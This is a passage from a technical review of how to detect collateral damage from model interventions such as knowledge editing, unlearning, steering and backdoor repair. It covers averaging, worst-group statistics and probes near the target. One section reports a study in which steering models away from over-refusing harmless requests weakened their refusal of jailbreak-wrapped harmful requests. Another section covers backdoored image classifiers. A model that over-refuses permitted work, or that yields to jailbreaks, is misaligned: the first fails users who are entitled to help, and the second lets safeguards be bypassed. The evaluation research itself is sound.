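An intervention's side effects can also depend on the language of the prompt. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using English prompts, then tested the same strength in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, most methods produced about as much of the target concept in these languages as in English, but 11 of 13 reduced the relevance of responses more. HyperSteer, which uses a second network to generate steering vectors, lowered relevance by 0.34 on a 0-to-2 scale in English and by 0.72 in the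 other languages. The English losses may be slightly too low, because Yang and colleagues measured them on the same prompts they used to choose the strengths.

Long answers make a broad suite take a lot of compute, especially when researchers repeat it at every intervention strength. Yang and colleagues ran tests that need little compute, such as MMLU, on 500 target concepts, and tests that need more, such as MATH and IFEval, on 50. A developer could save more compute by using the first kind to narrow the range of strengths and running the second kind only at the few that remain.

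Developers should keep a few tests out of the selection entirely. If a developer finds that the GSM8K score has fallen, lowers the intervention strength and tests GSM8K again, GSM8K has become a protected benchmark. The final check then needs to measure an ability that nobody has tested during selection.

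## How averages hide localized damage

A score on one benchmark is an average over many subjects, so it can hide a severe loss in one subject, just as the average over a suite can hide a failed test. How much of the loss shows up in the score depends on the share of questions it affects.

### The dilution rule

If an intervention lowers accuracy by d points on a share s of the questions and leaves the rest unchanged, the average falls by

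C = s × d.

If each group of questions g makes up a share w_g of the test and loses c_g points, then the overall loss is C = Σ w_g c_g. A group that improves has a negative c_g, which cancels part of the loss in other groups.

A large loss of accuracy in a few subjects barely changes a model's overall MMLU score. EvalScope's *MMLU*, a reference page for an evaluation tool, lists 166 questions on virology, 144 on college biology and 100 on computer security. These 410 questions are 2.9 percent of the 14,042 in the benchmark. If a model's accuracy on them fell from 65 percent to the guessing rate of 25 percent, its MMLU score would fall by only 1.2 points. A gain of 1.2 points on the other questions would hide the loss.

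Damage to a single subject is even harder to see. Fifty of the 57 subjects are so small that accuracy in any one of them could fall from 65 to 25 percent without lowering the MMLU score by one point. The same fall in professional law, which has 1,534 questions, would lower the score by 4.4 points, while in computer security it would lower the score by only 0.3 points.

Perplexity follows the same rule on a logarithmic scale. If a share s of tokens each lose d nats of log-probability, perplexity is multiplied by exp(s × d). When 1 percent of tokens lose 2 nats each, perplexity rises by only about 2 percent, yet a 2-nat loss can cut a token's probability from 74 to 10 percent.

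The value of s depends on the choice of text. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) cites a 1988 count of words outside the 10,000 most common in English. There were 53 to 68 such words per thousand in books, magazines and newspapers, but only about 17 per thousand in conversation between college graduates. If each word is one token and the loss on every rare word rises by 2 nats, perplexity rises by 11 to 15 percent on the printed text and by 3.5 percent on the conversation.

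Even a large rise in perplexity doesn't show where the damage is. Singh and colleagues asked 27 compressed models, published by two outside providers, to define 429 rare words. At the strongest compression, one model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 44.7 percent, and it lost 3.6 percent of its correct definitions. Another model's perplexity rose by 47.6 percent, but it lost 43.6 percent of its correct definitions. Some models kept using words they could no longer define. One no longer recognized "dirge" as an English word, but still wrote, "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

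Log loss has no upper limit, so a few tokens with extreme losses can also dominate the average. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 invented facts. Between the fifth and twelfth passes through the data, average loss on new questions about those facts rose by 60 percent, while the failure rate rose only from 12.4 to 15.2 percent. Perplexity can therefore understate damage to a few tokens when it is moderate and overstate it when it is extreme.

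### How the ranking reverses

Two hypothetical methods change behavior by the same amount. Method V loses 2 points in every subject, while Method W loses 40 points in virology, college biology and computer security and none elsewhere. W looks better on MMLU, where it loses 1.2 points on average and V loses 2.0. V is far better on a test of only those three subjects, where it loses 2 points and W loses 40. W has the smaller average loss on any test where the three subjects make up less than 5 percent of the questions.

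Whether V or W loses more on MMLU depends on how the score is averaged. Some evaluators average the 57 subject scores instead of counting every question equally. The three damaged subjects then have a combined weight of 3/57, or 5.3 percent, and W's loss rises to 2.1 points, slightly more than V's. Papers should therefore state how their MMLU scores were averaged.

Language models do suffer such lopsided losses. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that removing many of a Qwen model's weights barely affected its English but badly damaged its ability to write answers in languages such as Swahili. Unlearning can also cause this problem. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) found a case where perplexity rose about a hundredfold on text close to the target but not at all on general text.

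### A flat curve and a sudden drop

Dilution also distorts the shape of a behavior–capability curve. In the invented example below, damage begins in a topic that makes up 3 percent of the test and spreads to other topics only after accuracy on that topic has fallen to chance.

| Strength | Loss on the 3% (points) | Loss on the other 97% (points) | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.3 |
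| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 40 | 10 | 10.9 |

With 1,500 questions and 4 percent of answers flipping for unrelated reasons, the 95 percent interval is about 1 percentage point either way, so the first three losses would be indistinguishable from zero. The curve would seem to show no loss at first and then a sudden drop, and a developer would reasonably pick a strength of 3 or 4. At those strengths, the model would have lost most or all of its knowledge of the topic.

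Real curves can drop this sharply. *MLUBench* (2026) applied unlearning repeatedly to models that handle both images and text. With a method called GD, the score on an unrelated benchmark fell from 0.528 after the first round to 0.155 after the second and 0.005 after the third. The paper suggests that slight damage from each round accumulates. Separate curves for each topic would help distinguish a real threshold from local damage that had been growing since the first round.

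### Tuning against the average

A limit on the average loss only loosely limits the loss in a small topic. If a developer allows the average to fall by ε, a topic with share s can lose up to ε/s when nothing else changes. A 1-point limit on MMLU would permit a 34-point loss across the three subjects above, and more if the model improved elsewhere.

The same arithmetic affects any search that rewards behavior change and penalizes average loss. A one-point loss in computer security adds one-fifteenth as much to the penalty as a one-point loss in professional law. If two settings change behavior equally, the search will select the one whose damage is in small subjects. This bias is weaker when damage to different subjects rises and falls together.

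### Damage to single classes in image models

The most detailed evidence comes from image classification. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song et al., 2026) studied models with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that makes the model give the attacker's chosen label to any image containing a trigger. Several methods can remove a backdoor by changing the model's weights, but like other interventions, they can damage what the model does well.

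For each method, Song and colleagues saved the model at several stages or strengths. They kept the versions in which the attack worked at most 10 percent of the time, then chose the one with the highest average accuracy on normal images. Only after making that choice did they look at each class separately. These are some of their results on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, averaged over three runs:

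| Attack | Repair method | Change in average accuracy (points) | Average loss in worst fifth of classes (points) | Loss in worst class (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Fine-tuning | +1.98 | 3.27 | 9.00 |
| WaNet | ANP | +2.20 | 4.32 | 16.67 |
| Input-Aware | ANP | +0.22 | 6.35 | 11.33 |
| Input-Aware | D3 | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |

After the WaNet attack, ANP, which removes suspect neurons, raised average accuracy by 2.20 points, but the worst class lost 16.67 points. Fine-tuning gained slightly less on average but did much less harm to its worst class. After the Input-Aware attack, the ranking of ANP and D3 also reverses when they are compared by worst-class change instead of average change.

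Some of these worst-class losses are probably noise, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. If a repair flipped 10 percent of answers at random, half in each direction, the worst of 100 classes would appear to lose about 8 points. Fine-tuning's 9.00-point loss may therefore be mostly noise. ANP's 16.67-point loss is more convincing because the worst class in all three runs was the one the attacker had targeted, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

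However, in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, the attacker's target was not the worst class in any run. Different repair methods also damaged mostly different classes. Song and colleagues compared the most damaged fifth of classes for each pair of methods and found a median overlap of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.11 for random choices.

Song and colleagues' results show that choosing versions by their average did not prevent the damage. They did not test choosing versions by their worst class, so they cannot tell whether using the average caused it. Language models have no fixed list of classes, and their losses may differ in size from these.

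### Looking below the average

Reporting a score for each topic, or a summary of the worst topics, can reveal localized damage, but these measures need more questions and can make harmless interventions look damaging. The table below shows three summaries for methods V and W on an imaginary test with 57 subjects and 100 questions per subject. The last column gives the loss that each summary would show on average for a harmless intervention that changes 7 percent of answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right.

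| Summary | True loss, V (points) | True loss, W (points) | Expected loss from noise alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all subjects | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Average of the worst fifth | 2.0 | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| Worst subject | 2.0 | 40.0 | 6.1 |

The worst-subject loss clearly shows W's damage, but V's damage is too small to distinguish from the noise in that measure. Four times as many questions would halve the noise. The average is much better at detecting V's small loss, which is spread evenly across subjects, so researchers should report both the average and a summary of the worst subjects.

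Separate scores for each subject show where the damage is, but each score has its own sampling error. With 100 questions and 7 percent of answers flipping, a subject's score has a standard error of 2.6 points. Testing 57 subjects at the usual 5 percent level would produce about three false alarms for a harmless intervention. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5 percent, a researcher would have to ignore losses below about 8 points.

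That is good enough to catch a 40-point collapse, but not a 5-point loss. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) give a formula for a test's power, the probability that it detects a real loss. Rearranged, it gives the number of questions needed as

N = p(t + z)² / δ²,

where p is the flip rate, δ the loss to detect, t the cutoff for significance in standard errors and z the margin that sets the power. For a 5-point loss, a 7 percent flip rate, the stricter cutoff (t = 3.13) and 80 percent power (z = 0.84), N is about 440 per subject. That makes 25,000 questions in total, nearly twice as many as MMLU has.

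*SureMap* (2024) explains that a small group's own average is noisy, while the average over all groups is steadier but generally biased as an estimate for any one group. Combining a topic's average with the average over all topics would produce fewer false alarms, but it would also understate a real collapse on that topic by pulling its estimate toward the overall average.

**Worst-group loss.** Like the minimum across benchmarks, the worst result among many groups looks bad even when nothing is wrong. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated content moderation in ten languages, each with a true error rate of 10 percent. The gap between the best and worst languages averaged 9.2 percentage points with 100 cases per language and 4.6 points with 400. Detecting one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest took about 200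 cases per language, and detecting a 5-point difference took about 800.

Ordinary error bars don't fix this. In the same simulations, 95 percent intervals computed with a standard resampling method contained a true 10-point gap only 64 to 76 percent of the time. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that many common measures of differences between groups are biased in a similar way. When they corrected for the bias on a real dataset, differences that had looked statistically significant were no longer significant.

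A better approach is to ask how bad the worst group would look by chance. For each benchmark, Kübler and colleagues count the answers that went from right to wrong (b) and from wrong to right (c), and compute

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Their "max drop" test takes the largest z across benchmarks and compares it with the largest values from simulations in which every flip is equally likely to go either way.

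The study tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B with weights stored in 8 bits. Over 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, accuracy fell by 0.11 points, and a test on the pooled questions found nothing unusual (p = 0.21). But on GPQA, a set of 1,192 difficult science questions, 17 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 went from wrong to right. The max drop test gave p = 0.014. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the study made 17 such comparisons. Even if none of them involved real damage, there would be about a one-in-five chance of at least one p-value this low.

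In simulations, the max drop test was the most powerful when a single benchmark got worse, and pooling was the most powerful when they all did. Running both tests increases the chance of a false alarm, so researchers who run both should use a stricter cutoff for each.

A tail average, taken over the worst fifth of groups, is a compromise between the overall average and the single worst score. Song and colleagues point out that a worst-class loss of 30 points could be an isolated failure or the largest of many, such as 30, 28, 26 and 24. The tail average distinguishes these cases and is less noisy than a single worst score. It still needs a noise baseline, because they count every gain as zero. The result can therefore never be negative, and noise alone can make it positive.

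All these summaries also depend on how researchers group the questions. If an intervention damages a model's knowledge of one virus, and questions about that virus are spread across virology, medicine and history, each subject's score dilutes the loss again.

**Low quantiles of change.** Researchers can avoid choosing groups by measuring the change on every question or token and reporting the worst few percent. Right-or-wrong scores are too coarse for this, so the natural measure is the change in the correct answer's log-probability. If an intervention ruins 3 percent of the answers, the 1st percentile of these changes will fall sharply, but the 5th may hardly move.

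Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the median and 95th percentile of token loss alongside the mean. Subtracting the original model's loss on each token before computing these statistics works better for detecting localized damage. A token whose probability falls from 74 to 10 percent has a new loss of only 2.3 nats. That token would not stand out in one of their small story-writing models, where the 95th percentile was already 5.57 nats.

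Low quantiles are noisy too. The 1st percentile of 1,500 questions depends on about 15 of them, and some answers change for no important reason. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model or moved it to different software or hardware, 1.3 to 2.8 percent of scored answers flipped. Rerunning the original model gives a baseline for this noise, as it does for flips. A low quantile also doesn't show whether the worst items have anything in common, so someone has to read them.

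### When the average is the right cost

A company that deploys a model may have good reason to prefer an average. If u_g is the share of its users' questions about topic g, the expected increase in wrong answers per question is Σ u_g c_g. Suppose virology, biology and computer security make up 0.1 percent of the questions put to a customer service chatbot. Method W would then cause 4 extra wrong answers per 10,000 questions, while method V would cause 200. The company should choose W, but it would choose V if it compared the methods by worst-subject loss. Song and colleagues also accept average accuracy as a valid measure of a model's overall usefulness.

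This argument supports an average weighted by real use, but ordinary benchmark scores aren't weighted that way. Almost 11 percent of MMLU questions concern professional law, and few deployers will see that proportion in use. At a laboratory where a third of the questions fall in the three damaged subjects, W would lose 13 points on average, while V would still lose only 2.

The calculation also treats every mistake as equally harmful. If a wrong answer in topic g does harm v_g, the expected harm is Σ u_g v_g c_g, and a rare topic with dangerous errors can outweigh a common one. Usage can change after deployment, and a developer who releases a model's weights will not know who is using it or for what. That developer has no single set of usage shares to apply and should publish the topic scores so that each deployer can calculate its own average.

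## Probes aimed at what lies near the target

A targeted probe tests only where damage is likely, usually close to the target, so the damage isn't diluted in a broad average. When ROME edits a fact, for example, the subjects with the most similar keys shift the most. Similarly, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, found that after unlearning, answers deteriorated most for the retain-set examples closest to the forget set in the model's internal activations.

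What to test near the target depends on the intervention. After an edit, researchers test other facts about similar subjects. After unlearning, they test harmless knowledge from the same field, and after steering, they test related behaviors.

### Neighboring facts after an edit

The standard editing test comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts for researchers to insert into models. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to New York, the test uses prompts about other things in Paris, such as the Louvre, and checks whether the edited model still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "New York". The *neighborhood score* is the share of these prompts on which it does. Many papers also report *locality*, the share of unrelated questions that the edited model answers exactly as the original did. *Towards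 Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) still uses this definition.

Both measures can miss serious damage. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome. Mentioning the Louvre then made the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome" and raised the logits of related words such as "Vatican". The neighborhood score misses the Obama error because its prompts never mention the edited subject, and it misses the change to "Vatican" because it compares only two answers.

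Their replacement, CounterFact+, puts the edited fact in front of each prompt. On the original test, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J scored 79 percent after editing with either ROME or a constrained form of fine-tuning, compared with 83 percent unedited. On CounterFact+, it scored 54 percent after fine-tuning and 33 percent after ROME. The unedited model's score also fell, to 63 percent, perhaps because models tend to repeat a name that has just appeared in the prompt. The fair comparison is with this lower baseline, against which ROME lost 30 points and fine-tuning 9, rather than the 4 points each appeared to lose on the original test.

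On these prompts, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions over all possible next tokens. Adding the edited fact to the prompts raised this divergence about fivefold for ROME and less than twofold for fine-tuning.

Even CounterFact+ doesn't test other facts about the edited subject. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests these with prompts such as "The color of Eiffel Tower is". The table shows how often GPT-J preferred the true answer to the newly inserted one after a single edit.

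| Version | Neighboring subject | Neighboring subject, with edited fact in front | Unrelated fact about the edited subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 82.4% | 62.0% | 79.7% |
| ROME | 79.5% | 30.4% | 11.9% |
| MEMIT | 82.5% | 30.6% | 17.4% |
| PMET | 81.5% | 39.8% | 27.7% |

MEMIT looks harmless on the standard test, but after an edit, the model ranks the inserted answer above the correct one for 83 percent of the unrelated facts about the edited subject. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, for example, the model may answer "New York" when asked the tower's color. A general benchmark would almost never reveal this, because hardly any of its questions mention the Eiffel Tower.

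The cause seems to lie largely in attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. After an edit, parts of the model attend too strongly to the edited subject. When Wang and colleagues restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the average probability of the inserted answer fell by 54 percent on one of the two harder tests and 90 percent on the other.

Some neighboring facts should change, however. If an edit replaces the president of the United States, the First Lady should change too, but the capital and the currency should not. A test that penalizes every change near the subject would penalize a model for correctly updating the First Lady. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) therefore builds two sets of neighboring facts for each edit, those that should change and those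 that should stay the same.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) uses a language model to write three questions about each edited subject. For an edit to the British head of state, the questions might cover the country's geography, currency or history. The instructions rule out questions about officeholders, because other edits in the same batch may change those answers. They also ask for common knowledge that the edited model probably had before the edit, so the questions can detect its loss. But this probably also favors answers with large margins over the alternatives, so the questions may miss milder damage.

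### Adjacent knowledge after unlearning

Xu and colleagues compared 15 unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on RWKU, a benchmark for removing real-world knowledge that includes questions about neighboring facts. The original model scored 87.6 on the neighboring facts and the unlearned versions scored between 61.4 and 81.4, but every version's MMLU score was within 0.6 points of the original's 63.3. The version with the lowest neighbor score, which used a method called RULE, had the same MMLU score as the original. RULE rewards a model for refusing to answer questions about the target, so some of its drop on neighboring facts may come from refusing harmless questions.

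In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) look for damage in two ways. They define a *knowledge hole* as a valid question that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set doesn't contain the answer.

One set of questions covers adjacent knowledge. It tests RMU, a method that disrupts a model's activations on the forget set while preserving them on other text. The tested model was a published 7-billion-parameter model that had undergone RMU to remove hazardous biology knowledge. A language model wrote a harmless question about each of five keywords from each of 200 texts in the biology forget set. A filter then removed invalid questions and any that the forget set could help answer, which left 105 of the original 1,000.

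For the other set, they trained a second language model by reinforcement learning to find questions that the unlearned model answered badly. They gave the highest reward for valid questions that produced gibberish, and kept only those. After they applied the same filter and removed near-duplicates, 75 questions remained for RMU.

They repeated the process for three methods meant to remove harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons. A judge model graded responses from 1 to 10, and a score of 1 usually meant the response was incomplete or gibberish.

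| Method | MMLU before | MMLU after | Adjacent prompts scoring 1 | Searched-for prompts scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 0.535 | 0.512 | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| GAKL | 0.535 | 0.516 | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| NPOGD | 0.535 | 0.536 | 31.7% | 82.3% |
| RMU | 0.585 | 0.574 | 45.7% | 98.7% |

The original models almost never scored 1 on any of these prompts, so the damage is real. But the 98.7 percent for RMU doesn't measure how often the model fails in general, because every prompt found by the search had already produced gibberish once. A figure near 100 percent was almost certain as long as the model failed again on the same questions.

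The 45.7 percent rate for adjacent prompts is a better guide because Ko and colleagues wrote those questions without looking at the unlearned model's answers. With 105 prompts, the 95 percent interval runs from about 36 to 55 percent. The rate applies only to questions written from keywords in the forget set, and users may ask different ones.

Researchers could learn more from a search by also running it against the original model, with the same number of attempts, and comparing how many failures it finds in each. The comparison matters when they try to repair the damage. Ko and colleagues added some of the prompts they had found to LLMU's retain set and repeated the unlearning three times. After each round, a new search produced a set in which 87 to 95 percent of prompts scored 1. Because each search kept only failures, these figures can't show whether failures had become rarer.

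The search is most useful for showing where the damage is. For RMU, it mostly found failures on questions about viruses and vaccines, which are close to the target. For the other three methods, it also found failures on questions about food, folklore and history. After NPOGD, one model responded with gibberish when asked how to catch a butterfly. Nobody would have written that question to check the effects of removing knowledge about drugs and weapons, so probes near the target can't replace a broader search.

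Adjacent prompts can also serve as the capability axis of a full curve. Ko and colleagues tested LLMU at three points in training:

| Training step | Harmful responses | Average score on adjacent prompts | Adjacent prompts scoring 1 | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 7.16 | 0% | 6.50 |
| 600 | 4% | 7.01 | 0.6% | 6.32 |
| 740 | 0% | 3.45 | 38.5% | 5.08 |

By step 600, harmful responses had almost disappeared and the adjacent score was still close to the original 7.26. Training until no harmful responses remained then cut the adjacent score in half. The forget set had only 50 examples, so the last improvement was a change in just two responses. A developer looking at this curve would probably stop near step 600 and test more harmful prompts before training further.

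Damage can also spread to text with a similar form. You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. They took harmless patterns from the answers in the forget set, such as step-by-step instructions or the phrase "fill A with B", and used them in prompts about benign topics. RMU lowered response quality on these prompts by more than 79 percent, but only modestly lowered scores on standard benchmarks. A probe set that varies only the subject would miss this damage.

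### Related behaviors after steering

Steering has no single fact or topic at its center, so researchers have to decide which behaviors are close to the target behavior. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity, which means changing only what the developer intended, into three kinds. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps a behavior closely related to the target, and robust specificity means it keeps that behavior under unusual or adversarial conditions.

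Their main experiment steers models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The related behavior is refusing requests that really are harmful. To test it under adversarial conditions, they put jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's safeguards) in front of the harmful requests. These are the results for two of their five steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Kind of specificity | Measure | Unsteered | Change with linear probe (points) | Change with partial orthogonalization (points) |
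|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | MMLU accuracy | 55% | 0 | −1 |
| General | GSM8K accuracy | 45% | +2 | +2 |
| Control | Safe responses to harmful requests | 97% | −10 | −3 |
| Robust | Safe responses to harmful requests with jailbreaks | 55% | −30 | −25 |

A developer who checked only MMLU and GSM8K would approve both methods. Partial orthogonalization would also do well on ordinary harmful requests, as expected, since it removes the part of the steering vector that overlaps with genuine refusal. The damage appears only in the jailbreak test. Across four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and five methods, safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 cases, by 5 to 30 points. On harmful requests without jailbreaks, the changes ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 5.

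Goyal and Daumé suggest an explanation. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a jailbreak moved the activations for a harmful request toward those for harmless ones. So a vector that makes the model comply with requests that look harmless will also make it comply with disguised harmful ones. Using jailbreaks to tune the steering might help, but it may not protect against new attacks.

Models steered to rely on a supplied document instead of their memory showed a similar pattern. They could still answer from memory when they had no document, but irrelevant or misleading documents distracted them more easily.

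Other papers test a wider range of behaviors. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) steers harmful generation, bias and hallucination, and measures the effects on ten other behaviors, including sycophancy and moral judgment. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measures how steering one behavior affects every other behavior on a list of 67. It covers three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and includes only the 47 to 52 steering vectors per model that reliably changed their target behavior.

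For each vector, they generated responses to 96 prompts at five strengths, all within a range where the text stayed intact. A judge model scored every response on all 67 behaviors from 1 to 4. If M_ij is the average slope of behavior j's score as the strength of vector i increases, and w_i is the width of vector i's usable range, then the side effect is

Δ_ij = w_i M_ij.

Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs had a statistically significant side effect, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviors. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the judge's scale. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the effects don't come from disturbing the model in general.

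The effect of steering behavior A on behavior B often differed from the effect of steering B on A. Steering Gemma 3 4B to be thorough made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs. The cosine similarity of two steering vectors, which is commonly used to predict side effects, is the same in both directions, so it can't predict these differences. It explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best adjusted version explained 23 percent. A vector with little similarity to the refusal vector could still change refusal, so that similarity isn't a reliable way to choose which behaviors to test.

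Ong and colleagues instead forecast the effects from ordinary, unsteered text. They fit a matrix W that predicts how a change at the steering layer will appear several layers later, and a linear probe r_j that detects behavior j at that later layer. The forecast effect of steering vector v_i on behavior j is the dot product of Wv_i and r_j. Among the largest tenth of forecast effects, the forecast direction was correct 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction.

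The forecasts were much less accurate about the full pattern of side effects. Their rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, while two halves of the measured data agreed with each other at 0.79 to 0.91. Developers can use such forecasts to decide what to test first, but the forecasts can't replace the tests.

Many of these side effects are not damage. A single pattern, from terse answers to long, explanatory ones, accounted for about 64 percent of the variation, and a developer who steers a model to be concise wants it to explain less. The scores also come from a judge model, and blind human ratings matched its ordering on only four of fifteen main behaviors.

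### Changes inside the model

All these probes depend on someone choosing the right questions or behaviors. TRIAGE, Ataee and Triantafillou's evaluation method, also measures how unlearning changes the model internally. It uses three sets of text: the forget set, an adjacent set from the same field that the model should retain, and a generic set from Wikipedia.

For each weight θᵢ in the layers they study, they compute how strongly the prediction error L on a set of texts C responds to small changes in that weight:

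Fᵢ(C) = (1/|C|) Σₓ (∂L(x)/∂θᵢ)².

They do this before and after unlearning, and call the results F and F′. The internal shift is

Δ(C) = 100 × ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of the vector. The *adjacency gap* is Δ(forget) − Δ(adjacent). A positive gap means that unlearning changed the model more with respect to the target than its neighbors.

TRIAGE then assigns the unlearned model to the first of four classes that fits:

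- *no-op*, if the shift is below 1.5 percent on every set
- *globally destructive*, if the shift on generic text exceeds 1 percent and is at least three-quarters of the larger of the other two
- *partially localized*, if the shift is larger on the forget set than on the adjacent set
- *collateral dominant*, if the shift on the adjacent set is at least as large as on the forget set

Ataee and Triantafillou tested 12 methods for removing hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B. They measured adjacent accuracy with MMLU's questions on virology, college biology and computer security. The table shows one method from each class and gives each accuracy drop as a percentage of the starting score.

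| Method | Class | Shift, forget | Shift, adjacent | Shift, generic | Accuracy drop, forget | Accuracy drop, adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | No-op | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.23% | −0.5% | 0.0% |
| RMU | Partially localized | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| DPO | Collateral dominant | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| GA | Globally destructive | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 55.1% | 57.4% |

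RMU is the method mentioned earlier that raised perplexity about a hundredfold on adjacent text but not at all on generic text. It was the only one of the 12 methods classed as partially localized, yet it still caused a 27.9 percent relative drop in adjacent accuracy. That classification is uncertain because the 95 percent intervals for its forget and adjacent shifts overlap. RMU was classed differently on other models, as a no-op on Qwen3 32B and as collateral dominant on Zephyr 7B. The class therefore describes a method on a particular model and may not carry over to others.

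The internal and behavioral results often differ. Ataee and Triantafillou define a behavioral gap as the relative accuracy drop on the forget set minus the drop on the adjacent set. Across the 12 methods, its correlation with the adjacency gap was −0.13. For four methods, including DPO, accuracy fell more on the forget set than on the adjacent set, but the internal shift was larger on the adjacent set.

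That correlation is weak evidence that the two measures are unrelated. With only 12 methods, the 95 percent interval is about −0.66 to 0.48. Three of the methods barely changed the model, and four damaged it so badly that accuracy fell by more than half on both sets, which limits how large a behavioral gap could be. Among the other five, the correlation is about 0.55, but five points are too few to establish a relationship.

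One explanation for the disagreement is that the accuracy test missed real damage, since a model can do well on any forced-choice test without being able to write a sentence on the subject. The perplexity results support this explanation. DPO lowered adjacent accuracy by only 6.6 percent but multiplied perplexity on adjacent text by roughly 10²⁸, an average extra loss of about 64 nats per token. A model that gives biology text so little probability is unlikely to write it. Perplexity on adjacent text also rose by a factor of at least 100,000 for the other three methods whose gaps had opposite signs.

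Like a large KL divergence, a large internal shift does not prove damage. F measures how sensitive the prediction error is to each weight, not how much the model knows. An intervention could change that sensitivity without changing any answers, either by making the model more or less confident or by moving a computation to different weights.

The huge increases in perplexity make hidden damage seem more likely for the four methods with opposite signs. Without such an increase, the adjacency gap alone would not be enough to tell whether a method had caused hidden damage. Ataee and Triantafillou treat the gap as a reason to run more tests, and the most useful test would be to have the model write answers to adjacent questions.

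### Where removal ends and damage begins

One question Ko and colleagues found by searching was about how virology relates to fields such as medicine and biochemistry. The original model answered it well, but the RMU model produced disconnected fragments. Someone could argue that this failure was intended, because RMU was supposed to remove hazardous knowledge about biology, and virology is part of biology.

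Whether losing knowledge near the target counts as damage depends on what the developer meant to remove. If the target is everything in the forget set, it includes much of ordinary virology, because the set comes from biology papers that also contain much harmless material. Ko and colleagues take a similar view when they exclude any question that the forget set could help answer, even a benign one about what COVID-19 is. This is probably why only 105 of their 1,000 adjacent questions survived the filter. But if the target is only knowledge that would help someone cause harm, a model that can no longer explain COVID-19 is damaged, and the 105 questions don't measure all of that damage.

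The purpose of the intervention is the better standard, because developers use RMU to make a model less dangerous and a forget set only roughly describes the danger. Ataee and Triantafillou propose a rule that fits this view: no question in the adjacent set may require the information the developer wants to remove. They point out that no measurement of the model can establish whether the questions follow this rule, so someone has to read them and compare them with a written description of the target.

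The question about virology and medicine passes easily, since answering it requires no dangerous knowledge. Questions about how viruses spread are harder to classify, because the answers are useful both to doctors and to people who want to cause an outbreak. Some of MMLU's virology questions may be of this kind, in which case part of RMU's 27.9 percent drop was intended.

Gibberish should count as damage even when the question is within the target, because a developer who wanted to remove all knowledge of virology would still want the model to say in clear English that it can't help. On adjacent prompts, RMU lowered the judge's average fluency grade from 4.83 to 2.89 out of 5.

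Researchers should decide what the target includes before they test the model. Otherwise, they could excuse any loss by deciding afterward that the target included it. They can sort the questions into those whose answers should change, those whose answers should stay the same, and those on which reasonable people disagree, and report each group separately. A hospital and a biosecurity agency could then use the same results, even if they disagree about whether a loss on the third group is good or bad.

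## Matching the strength of interventions

Researchers often want to compare two interventions at equal strength, such as a steering vector and a random one, or the same vector at two layers. Every method has a setting that controls its strength, but equal settings rarely produce equally strong interventions.

### Why raw coefficients don't compare

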